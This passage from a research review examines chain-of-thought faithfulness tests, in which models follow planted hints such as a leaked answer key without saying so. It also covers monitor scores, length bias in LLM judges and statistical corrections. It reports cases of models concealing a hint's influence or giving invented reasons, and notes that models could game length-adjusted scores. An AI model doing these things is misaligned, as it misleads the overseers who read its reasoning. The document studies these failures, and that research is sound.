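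The choice of classifier also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the pipeline, with 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.67, but with only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval was 0.16 to 0.90.

The mix of hints also affects these rankings. Each model's overall score pools all the answers that hints swayed, so a model swayed mainly by the unauthorized answer key will tend to score higher than one swayed mainly by an answer it supposedly gave earlier. Averaging the scores for each hint type with equal weights would remove this effect.

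### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Young attributes the disagreement to two different criteria. The pattern search checks whether the text mentions the hint, while Sonnet checks whether the text presents the answer as depending on it. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, and that after careful analysis it also arrived at B. The pattern search counts this as an admission because the text mentions the professor. Sonnet does not, because the text presents the model's own analysis as the reason for the answer.

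Young considers both readings defensible. For measuring faithfulness, it seems better to require the model to acknowledge that its answer depended on the hint. The model chose a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false and would mislead a reader who believed it. A mention may be enough for someone who only wants to find prompts that contain suspicious material, since the word "professor" in the explanation would at least point them to the hint.

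But dependence leaves more room for interpretation. In one of Young's examples, a model wrote that option D seemed most consistent with the "expected format". The pattern search found no reference to the metadata tag, but Sonnet counted the phrase as an implicit one. That seems generous, because a model could easily write the same words without a tag. Longer traces are likely to contain more such phrases.

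Neither criterion shows how strongly the hint affected the model's internal computation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared admissions with a causal measure based on activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run into another. Among 32 selected traces, two of which were too ambiguous to use, the correlation was 0.006. Among the nine traces where the cue had changed the answer, it was 0.577, but with so few cases that could easily be chance. The study treats the question as unresolved, which is fair for a sample this small.

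### Reasoning traces and final answers

Models that reason before answering produce two texts, a reasoning trace and a final response. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint.

| Where hint keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Reasoning trace only | 55.4% |
| Final response only | 0.5% |
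| Neither | 11.8% |

Young concludes that someone who reads only the final responses would miss more than half of the cases in which a hint had influence. But the traces typically ran to thousands of tokens, while many responses were a single letter. Some keywords were also ordinary words. "Source" counted as a reference to the metadata tag, "consistent" as one to the model's earlier answer, and "evaluation" as one to the grader. If such a word turned up by chance once every 1,000 words on average, a 3,000-word trace would contain at least one about 95% of the time, and a 20-word response about 2% of the time.

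Some evidence suggests that not all of the keyword matches were accidental. The median trace was 4,276 tokens when only the trace contained a keyword and 4,348 when neither the trace nor the response did. If most matches were accidental, the traces with a match should have been longer. Young also read more than 60 cases and found some in which the trace explicitly discussed the hint. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned that option A was correct, noted that the answer key listed C, and chose C, but its response contained only "C".

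That response omits the reason but doesn't give a false one, and the prompt had only asked the model to select one answer. A longer response can be worse if it gives a false reason. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's trace supported option B, but its response defended the hinted option, D, with a paragraph about diluted urine that did not appear in the trace.

Running the same keyword search on traces from prompts without the hint would show how many matches occur by chance. Asking for responses of a fixed length would separate a tendency not to disclose the hint from a tendency to answer briefly.

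### More reasoning effort

Making the same model reason for longer is a fairer test of length. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, as part of a larger study of 15 open-weight models. Their cues revealed something about the user, such as a political leaning, either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. A judge model read each trace without the final answer and decided whether it stated an intention to tailor the response to that preference, which is a stricter criterion than mentioning the cue.

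The researchers used three rates. The cue-following rate is the share of responses that side with the user's preference. The verbalized commitment rate is the share of those responses whose reasoning states the intention to do so. Unverbalized adoption combines them:

unverbalized adoption = cue-following rate × (1 − verbalized commitment rate)

If a model follows the cue in 60% of its answers and says it intends to in half of those, unverbalized adoption is 30%. If it starts saying so in 70% of those answers, unverbalized adoption falls to 18%, although the cue still influences just as many answers.

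This is roughly what happened with both sizes of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. As reasoning effort rose from low to high, unverbalized adoption fell in all four combinations of cue type and location. The cue-following rate changed little, so most of the drop came from more frequent statements of intent. Between medium and high effort, GPT-OSS-120B's traces became about six times as long, and its unverbalized adoption fell by 5 to 12 percentage points.

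Gema and colleagues could not tell whether the longer traces contained more substantive commitments, more formulaic attributions, or just more text in which the judge could find one. The pattern did not appear in DeepSeek V4 Pro or Inkling, but their traces lengthened by at most 1.5 and 2.7 times, so they were a weaker test. At their lower effort settings, both wrote shorter traces than GPT-OSS-120B did at high effort, yet they had lower estimates of unverbalized adoption. Trace length therefore doesn't explain the differences between these models, whatever its effect within each one.

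Using the same judge to score responses that did not follow the cue could help decide between the explanations. If statements of intent increased with effort as much in those responses as in the ones that followed the cue, the judge would probably be responding to the amount of text or to stock phrases. An increase only in responses that followed the cue would be better evidence of disclosure.

The researchers also tested a system prompt that told the models to credit every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer. On all three Qwen3.5 models, this prompt increased the share of responses that followed a cue in the user's message without stating an intention to do so. Models can apparently cite more sources without disclosing which one decided the answer.

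### Omission as compression

The hint test may also be too harsh if models omit hints because they compress their explanations, as Zaman and Srivastava argue. To test this, they considered giving models a larger token budget. But models may stop early anyway, and forcing them to continue may put them in unfamiliar conditions, so they drew more samples instead.

Their measure, faithful@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint. If n samples switch to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, then for each question

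faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the chance of choosing k samples without a single mention. If five of 100 samples mention the hint, faithful@1 is 5% and faithful@16 is 59%.

Taking the best of k explanations rewards volume, just as scoring a single long explanation can. With k = 16, the evaluator gives full credit if an influential hint is mentioned in any of the 16 explanations, and doesn't penalize mentions of hints that had no influence. Suppose Model C mentions influential hints in 50% of its samples and other hints in 7%, and its samples are independent. Over 16 samples, it would mention nearly every influential hint at least once, but also 69% of the others.

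Faithful@k doesn't rise automatically, since the curves for metadata tags and black squares stayed flat. It is a reasonable check on whether a model can mention a hint at all. But showing that the mentions reflect the hint's influence requires a second curve for hints that left the answer unchanged.

The researchers also tested whether reasoning that never names the hint can still carry its influence. First they added the hint to the prompt but kept the reasoning the model had written without it. The resulting rise in the probability of the hinted answer is the hint's direct effect. Then they removed the hint from the prompt and inserted the reasoning the model had written with it. The rise here is the indirect effect, which passes through the reasoning. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three models on all three tasks.

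But a reader still can't tell from this where the influence came from. A trace that argues persuasively for the professor's answer can reflect the professor's influence without disclosing it. In the published version of their paper, Zaman and Srivastava claim only that "the absence of hint words alone does not prove unfaithfulness". That is right, and the presence of hint words doesn't prove faithfulness either.

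### Three controls

An evaluator can add false alarms to the hint test with three control conditions.

The first control repeats the question without a hint to measure how often the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway. If a model changes its answer on 12% of reruns, and the changes are spread evenly over three other options, it would land on the hinted option 4% of the time by chance. In *Lie to Me*, hints swayed MiniMax-M2.5 in 20.2% of runs on average, so at that rate about a fifth of the answers counted as swayed would be due to chance. The study reduced this risk by using settings that make a model's output as repeatable as possible.

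*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) uses this control across eleven models. It takes the rate at which a model follows a hint without saying so and subtracts the rate at which it picks the same option with no hint. For simple hints, the difference was positive for every model, though it varied by an order of magnitude. For complex hints, which a model has to work out before it can use them, there was little unacknowledged hint-following beyond the baseline, except in Qwen3.5-122B, where the difference was 0.17. Leaving out questions the models couldn't solve unaided roughly halved the rate at which they followed complex hints.

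Subtracting a baseline does not remove the advantage that verbose models get. Suppose a model chooses an option 10% of the time without a hint and 30% of the time with one. Its concealed following is how often it chooses the hinted option without mentioning the hint, minus the 10% baseline. If it never mentions hints, this is 30 − 10 = 20 points. If it mentions hints half the time, whether or not they influenced its answer, this is 15 − 10 = 5 points. The model then looks much more open, even though its mentions carry no information about the hint's influence.

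The second control addresses this by scoring hints that left the answer unchanged. Evaluators often already have the data. In *Lie to Me*, the five types of hint that added text produced 29,880 runs, of which 10,276 counted as swayed. Judging the swayed answers with Sonnet cost $48.99, so judging the other 19,604 would cost about $93 at the same rate.

In these runs, a model may mention the professor to explain why the professor is wrong. That report is accurate and shouldn't count as a false alarm, so the classifier should look for a claim that the answer depended on the hint. Hints are also more likely to fail on questions where the model is confident, and it may write less about those. Comparing swayed and unswayed answers to the same question, over repeated samples, would reduce this problem. The hints should also point away from the model's usual answer, so that they don't duplicate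 a reason it already had.

The third control is an inert hint, which resembles the real one but doesn't point to any answer. An evaluator could write that a Stanford professor had reviewed the question, or include a metadata tag with only an identification number. This control measures how readily the model mentions material of that kind and whether extra text alone changes its answer. An evaluator has to check that the hint is inert, since even mentioning a professor might make a model more cautious.

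### g-mean²

Guan and colleagues (2025) proposed a score that combines the first two controls. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used it to study models trained to reason more briefly. For this score, a monitor (a second language model) reads only the chain of thought and flags it if the hint seems to have influenced the answer.

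Let X be 1 if the prompt contains the hint, Y be 1 if the model gives the hinted answer, and Z be 1 if the monitor flags the reasoning. Some of the hinted answers would have occurred anyway, and nobody can tell which. The total effect (TE) of the hint gives a minimum for the share that the hint caused:

TE = P(Y = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0)

R = TE ÷ P(Y = 1 | X = 1)

A good monitor should flag at least this share of the hinted answers, so the score divides the flagging rate by R and caps the result at 1:

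adjusted hit rate = min(1, P(Z = 1 | X = 1, Y = 1) ÷ R)

It then multiplies this by a term for false alarms:

g-mean² = adjusted hit rate × √(TNR₀ × TNR₁)

TNR₀ is the share of no-hint responses that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. TNR₁ is the same share for responses where the hint was present but the model gave another answer. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model a question 1,000 times without a hint and 1,000 times with one. The model gives the hinted answer 100 times without the hint and 500 times with it. The total effect is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and R is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, so the hint caused at least 400 of the 500 hinted answers.

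Suppose these counts apply to both Model V and Model C. For V, the monitor flags 465 of the 500 hinted answers and 250 of the 500 other answers. For C, it flags 250 and 35. The monitor flags nothing when there is no hint, so TNR₀ is 1 for both. V's adjusted hit rate is 0.93 ÷ 0.8, which the cap reduces to 1, and its g-mean² is 1 × √(1 × 0.5) = 0.71. C's adjusted hit rate is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and its g-mean² is 0.625 × √(1 × 0.93) = 0.60.

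The talkative model scores higher, even though V and C have the same d′. A model can hardly mention a hint that isn't there, so TNR₀ is nearly always high, and averaging it with TNR₁ reduces the penalty for false alarms. Two related scores treat false alarms differently. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) takes its score from the MonitorBench benchmark and uses only the adjusted hit rate. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) multiplies the adjusted hit rate by TNR₁ alone, because TNR₀ varied little between its models.

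| Score | Model V | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hinted answers flagged | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| MonitorBench score | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| g-mean² | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Adjusted hit rate × TNR₁ | 0.50 | 0.58 |

V does better on the first three scores and C on the last, so an evaluator could reverse the ranking by choosing a different formula. Publishing the flagging rates themselves would let readers see that one model's explanations mention more than the other's.

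The adjusted hit rate also assumes that as many flags as possible fell on hint-caused answers, so it is an upper bound on the share of those answers that the monitor catches. *Learning to Be Monitored* proves this and derives a lower bound too. In the example, if all 250 flags on C's hinted answers fell on answers that the hint caused, the monitor would have caught 250 of 400, or 63%. But up to 100 of those flags could have fallen on answers that C would have given anyway, which would leave 150 of 400, or 38%. For V, the same reasoning gives a range of 91% to 100%.

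Lewis-Lim and colleagues calculate g-mean² only for questions where the hint has a positive total effect. Random variation can make an ineffective hint look effective on some questions, so they choose the questions using 60% of the samples and calculate the score from the other 40%.

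## Do automated judges and human readers reward length?

Most hint-test scores depend on a judge to decide whether an explanation admits the hint's influence. If the judge finds admissions more readily in longer text, verbose models gain an advantage in every score computed from its verdicts. In 2023, automated judges generally gave longer answers higher scores. In 2026, some judges give higher scores to text that elaborates on a point, while others give lower scores to obvious padding. Human readers tend to be more confident in answers with longer explanations. Evaluators can correct for a judge's errors, but a correction that ignores length can exaggerate a verbose model's advantage.

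### Three studies of newer judges

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that language models judging chatbots preferred longer answers, and Saito and colleagues found that this preference was stronger in model judges than in people. AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that uses a model judge, later added length-controlled win rates to offset this preference. Three studies from 2026 reached conflicting conclusions about newer judges.

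Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding new facts, so an unbiased judge should call the pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Three judges favored length, one was close to neutral, and one leaned toward brevity.

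Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences. The two answers in each pair came from different models, so they differed in content as well as length. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, and the researchers concluded that length bias had become small.

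All five of Soumik's judges were also among these 21:

| Judge | Correlation between length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the expanded answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

Even allowing for their different scales, the two columns differ on which judges favor length. With only 50 pairs, Soumik's smaller scores are uncertain. Claude's −0.12 means it preferred the shorter answer in six more pairs than it preferred the longer one, which could easily be chance. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, differences of 22 and 20 pairs, are harder to attribute to chance.

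Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, studied newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used 500 maths and science questions, each with two answers that reached the correct result, one clearer than the other. They padded one answer and checked whether the judge's verdict changed. Because judges sometimes change their verdicts when they see the same prompt twice, the researchers subtracted the rate of change under repetition from the rate under padding. They called a judge biased only if the difference was reliably above 5 percentage points.

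When the better answer was padded, all five judges from 2026 were biased by this standard, but against length. The padding made them less likely to choose that answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge, rewarded padding. Of the eight typed decision models tested, which are cheaper judges that return a probability for each option instead of writing text, three had a bias on the same test.

### Why the results differ

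Soumik used some of the same judges as Norman and colleagues, so the choice of models cannot explain their disagreement. A more likely reason is that Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers, in which length and quality vary together. If the longer answers a judge prefers are also better, the correlation cannot distinguish a bias toward length from good judgment.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that ordinary pairs of answers can hide a judge's length bias. They ran GPT-4o-mini on LLMBar, a benchmark in which people marked the better answer in each pair. On the ordinary pairs, the model chose the longer answer 55% of the time and the human labels favored it 56% of the time, so an evaluator who used only these pairs would have concluded that the model had no length bias. On one set of adversarial pairs, where the worse answer is superficially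 attractive, the model chose the longer answer 40% of the time, while the human labels favored it only 13% of the time.

The correlations that Norman and colleagues report are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, even two unrelated quantities would typically have a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction by chance. It is surprising that the correlations for all 21 judges fell below 0.011, especially if longer answers in the set were often better. One possible explanation is that the longer answer was mislabeled when results from both presentation orders were combined. Soumik's original analysis contained a similar error, which confused an answer's position with its length, and the corrected paper still includes a stray claim that all five judges prefer concise answers. Norman and colleagues caution against applying their result to other tasks or rubrics.

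Lukassen and colleagues' results depend on which answer had the padding. They adapted their test from the CALM benchmark, which pads only the worse answer. A judge biased against padding would still choose the better answer in CALM and appear unbiased. When the better answer is padded, the same bias leads to mistakes. Some of these verdicts may be reasonable, because padding can make an answer less clear, but the judges' prompt included an instruction to ignore length.

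Scoring format does not explain the conflict, since all three studies asked judges to compare two answers. That format limits how far their results apply to faithfulness tests, where a judge usually reads one explanation at a time. Lukassen and colleagues did not test judges on single explanations. Changing the instructions may not help much. Soumik tried a five-part scoring rubric, step-by-step analysis and swapping the order of the answers, and none consistently reduced length bias across judges.

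The remaining difference is the kind of text added. Soumik's expansions elaborated on the original answer, while Lukassen and colleagues added padding, and judges may treat the two differently.

### Padding and elaboration

Xu and colleagues compared elaboration and filler directly, using pairs of answers with equal content. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer in 100% of pairs but marked down answers lengthened with obvious filler, by an amount they do not report. They conclude that the bias concerns "apparent substance, not raw length". GPT-4o-mini's correlation in the study by Norman and colleagues was 0.010, so that test barely detected a very strong preference.

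Xu and colleagues then tested 15 judges on answers built from true and false statements. To some answers they added clauses that sounded authoritative but had no content. They estimated how strongly each judge favored these additions, as a coefficient on the log-odds scale. Leaving aside any effect of position, the coefficients imply the following choices between two equally accurate answers:

| Judge | Coefficient | Chance of choosing the elaborated answer |
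|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.78 | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 73% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 38% |

Comparisons alone cannot separate a judge's bias from real differences in quality, so these estimates rely on Xu and colleagues having assigned elaboration independently of accuracy. The result for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from a single set of 30 answers. Still, cheaper judges overall tended to favor elaboration, while the strongest hardly did. The difference matters because the strongest judges cost 10 to 100 times as much per comparison, which makes cheaper ones attractive for large evaluations.

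A judge that passes a padding test could still give verbose explanations higher scores, because verbose models rarely write obvious filler. A terse model might explain a loan decision by saying, "The income was too low." A verbose one might say, "The income was too low, which is a well-established consideration in responsible lending." The second explanation sounds more thorough but names no additional factor.

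Elaboration could also lead a judge to see admissions that aren't there. If a model writes that "the available information, including its source, supports B," a lenient judge might treat this as an admission that the professor's opinion mattered, much as Claude Sonnet 4 treated "expected format" as a reference to a metadata tag. The studies of length bias measured preferences between answers, so they don't show how often this happens.

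Length probably has the most influence in borderline cases like these. Lukassen and colleagues could check this for the typed decision models because those models output a probability with each verdict. Across most of the bias tests, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those with a probability above 0.9.

Formatting can also be mistaken for a length effect, because longer explanations often have more headings and bullet points. Soumik gave five judges the same content as plain prose and with formatting. Four strongly preferred the formatted version, with bias scores from 0.40 to 0.76, while GPT-4o scored 0.10. Every judge except Llama had a formatting score further from zero than its length score. On a subset of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges.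 Evaluators should therefore remove formatting before asking a judge to compare explanations.

### Does the coverage score penalize surplus text?

Some evaluators ask a judge to rate the reasoning itself instead of looking for a planted hint. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) wrote a prompt for this at Google DeepMind, in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A language model uses it to score a chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is whether a person could follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the chain of thought contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the evaluated model's answer.

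Coverage does not penalize extra text. In one of the prompt's examples, a chain of thought correctly finds that a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4 has a hypotenuse of 5. It then rejects this result, applies an invented "Newton's law of triangles" and gets 2.92. If the model's final answer is 5, the chain of thought still gets full marks for legibility and coverage.

This leniency suits the scores' purpose. Emmons and colleagues want to know whether someone monitoring a model could find evidence of bad intentions in its reasoning, and a few mistaken steps matter little if the evidence is there. They present the scores as distinct from faithfulness. But coverage resembles a hit rate with no penalty for false alarms. If an answer depends on five steps, a chain of thought that contains only those five can get the same coverage score as one that also contains 20 irrelevant steps. A reader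 of the longer text wouldn't know which steps mattered.

Emmons and colleagues suggest that a lot of irrelevant text might still lower the scores, either because the reasoning becomes hard to follow or because the judge cannot find the necessary steps. There is some evidence for the first effect, since the judge took off legibility points for reasoning that was "repetitive and circular", although no chain of thought scored below 2 out of 4. The researchers checked the judge by scrambling, translating or removing text, and the scores fell as expected, but they did not try adding text. Inserting increasing amounts of plausible reasoning from other questions would show how much a model could add before either score dropped.

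The coverage scores were also close to the maximum, ranging from 95.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verbosity therefore could not have raised them much further, and small differences between these models are weak evidence of which one explains itself better. The researchers advise against using the scores as a training target. A model trained to maximize coverage could learn to write down every line of reasoning it could think of.

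### Human readers

Longer explanations raised readers' confidence in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. If length raises confidence equally for right and wrong answers, it lowers readers' criterion for accepting an answer without changing their discrimination, which is their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose readers accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones when the explanations are short. If longer explanations lower their criterion by 0.3, they will accept 80% of right answers and 52% of wrong ones.

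The GPT-4 user study mentioned earlier doesn't isolate the effect of length, because it compared having an explanation with having none.

Ratings of quality are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues found that people gave higher scores to longer summaries in SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. The raters may have liked length for its own sake, or the longer summaries may have covered more of the original text. Researchers could test this by asking people to compare Soumik's expanded answers with the originals, but Soumik's human annotators compared only formatting.

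Human length bias would also affect corrections to automated judges, because these treat human labels as the truth. The bias may be smaller when annotators decide whether an explanation admits to using a hint, since that task is narrower than rating its quality. Evaluators can check by inserting the same admission into short and long explanations and seeing whether annotators find it equally often. They should also check whether annotators wrongly report an admission equally often in short and long explanations that contain none.

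### Correcting for the judge's errors

Running a judge several times does not remove its bias. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated runs, with a reliability of 0.992, but it also had the strongest preference for answers in a particular position. Adding judges may not help either if they make the same mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues found that the prompts that misled typed decision models also tended to mislead the language-model judges of 2026, with a correlation of 0.95.

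Evaluators can instead measure the judge's error rates and correct for them. Epidemiologists do this when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. The standard formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

Suppose a judge looks for admissions in explanations. Its sensitivity is the share of real admissions that it detects, and its specificity is the share of explanations without an admission that it correctly leaves unflagged. To estimate these rates, an evaluator compares the judge's verdicts with human labels on a calibration set. If θ is the true share of explanations with an admission, the share that the judge flags is

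p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term counts real admissions that the judge found, and the second counts false alarms. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge finds admissions in 80% of a verbose model's explanations and 60% of a concise model's. Its sensitivity is 0.95 for both, but its specificity is 0.50 for verbose explanations and 0.90 for concise ones. It therefore wrongly finds an admission in half of the verbose explanations that lack one and a tenth of the concise ones. An evaluator who pooled equal numbers of verbose and concise explanations without admissions would estimate a specificity of 0.70.

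| | Verbose model | Concise model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's uncorrected rate | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Corrected with the pooled specificity | 77% | 46% | 31 points |
| Corrected with separate specificities | 67% | 59% | 8 points |

With the pooled specificity, the calculation for the verbose model is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 ÷ 0.65, or 77%. With the verbose model's own specificity, it is 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or 67%.

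The pooled correction makes the verbose model's advantage larger, when most of that advantage came from the judge's errors. This happens because subtracting one corrected rate from the other gives

difference in θ = difference in p ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is less than 1 for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, so applying the same error rates to both models always widens the gap between them, whatever caused it.

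Lee and colleagues assume in their main analysis that the judge's error rates depend only on the true label. They acknowledge that length could also affect these rates, and suggest estimating them separately for short and long responses.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which correcting a judge's verdicts with the same error rates for both models made the estimate worse. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The uncorrected verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the corrected ones put it 33.0 points behind (95% confidence interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Fiedler did not test whether length was the reason, but any difference in how a judge treats two models can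 have this effect.

### When the correction becomes unstable

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is the judge's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. The correction is undefined when J is zero. When J is close to zero, the judge's verdicts barely help identify which explanations contain admissions, and dividing by J magnifies any error in the other numbers.

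In the example, J is 0.45 for verbose explanations and 0.85 for concise ones. If the judge's sensitivity were 0.85 instead of 0.95, the estimate would rise from 67% to 86% for the verbose model and from 59% to 67% for the concise model. Sensitivity could well be lower for verbose explanations, because a judge may overlook an admission in a long text. Some errors produce impossible results, such as an estimated admission rate of −50% for the verbose model if specificity is set to 0.15.

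Small calibration sets cause similar problems. The approximate standard error of θ is

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] ÷ J

where n is the number of explanations that only the judge reads, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled explanations without and with an admission. Suppose the judge reads 1,000 explanations of each length, and people label 100 of each kind at each length, or 400 in all. The 95% margin of error would be about 11 points for the verbose model and 5 for the concise one. The difference between them would be 8 points, give or take 12, so the evaluator couldn't tell which model admitted more.

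Another method, prediction-powered inference, avoids dividing by J. The evaluator has people label a random sample of the explanations, calculates how much the judge overcounts admissions in that sample, and subtracts this from the judge's overall rate. In the example, the judge overcounts by about 13 points for verbose explanations and 1 point for concise ones, so the corrected rates are again 67% and 59%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. With 200 random labels at each length, the margin of error on the difference falls from 12 points to about 8.

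But those 400 human labels alone would give a margin of about 9 points. Prediction-powered inference is only slightly better, and the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse. Lee and colleagues found similarly that none of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to make the corrected results more precise than the human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. An evaluator should calculate whether a judge would improve precision before paying for thousands of verdicts.

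The choice between the two corrections depends on where the human labels come from. Prediction-powered inference needs labels on a random sample of the explanations being evaluated, and Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if admissions are more common in the labelled set than in the rest. The Rogan–Gladen correction can handle that difference, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. An evaluator comparing verbose and concise explanations has most reason to doubt that the error rates stay the same, so it is safer to label a random sample at each length and use prediction-powered inference.

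Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing error rates between models, but a small one does not make sharing safe. On a set of maths questions, the confidence interval for the difference in J included zero. Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen, but the correction with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

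## Can length be adjusted away statistically?

Correcting for a judge's errors requires human labels at each length. Another approach needs only the judge's verdicts and the lengths of the texts. It estimates how much length swayed the verdicts, then removes that amount. This works if longer answers are no better than shorter ones. If they are better, the adjustment also removes some of their real advantage. Evaluators cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether longer answers are better.

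### Length-controlled win rates

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard method of adjusting for length. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and outputs the probability that the tested model's response is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

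Changing the prompt could change this score a lot. The baseline model has a win rate of 50% against itself by definition. Prompting it to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, and prompting it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts, which in simplified form is

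log-odds of winning = q + φ × tanh(ΔL/s) + g

Here q is the model's general quality relative to the baseline, and g adjusts for the instruction's difficulty. ΔL is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. Because tanh levels off at both ends, extra words matter less when a response is already much longer than the baseline's. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predictions with ΔL set to zero.

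Suppose that for one instruction q is −0.5, g is zero and the length term is +0.8. The log-odds are 0.3, so the model has a 57% chance of winning. Without the length term the log-odds are −0.5, and the chance falls to 38%.

The adjustment made the scores much harder to change with a prompt. The baseline model's win rates now ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with the human votes on Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models in common, the improvement had a p-value of 0.07. Agreement with Chatbot Arena cannot show that the length bias is gone, because the voters may share it.

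Even after adjusting for length, asking for concise answers lowered most models' scores. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had an adjusted win rate of 21.6% with the concise prompt and 33.8% with the verbose one. The adjustment may have been too weak, or the concise answers may have left out something useful. The regression cannot distinguish these possibilities.

### What the regression assumes

The regression gives each model a single level of quality, apart from the allowance for difficult instructions. If a model's longer responses are better than its shorter ones for reasons other than difficulty, the regression attributes the difference to length and the adjustment removes it.

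Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this by attacking their own method. They cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except where a response was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Because the short responses nearly always lost, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal lengths. Adding a penalty that keeps φ small reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A model could exploit a length-adjusted faithfulness score in a similar way, by giving almost no explanation whenever a full one would score badly.

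They also compared the regression with two simpler methods. One averages the win rate on responses longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between concise, standard and verbose prompts | Points gained by cutting responses |
|---|---|---|---|
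| No adjustment | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Division by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Separate averages for longer and shorter responses | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The regression did best on the first two measures. But it has to extrapolate when a model's responses are always much longer than the baseline's, because the data then include no equal-length comparisons that could confirm the prediction.

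### Why verdicts cannot separate quality from bias

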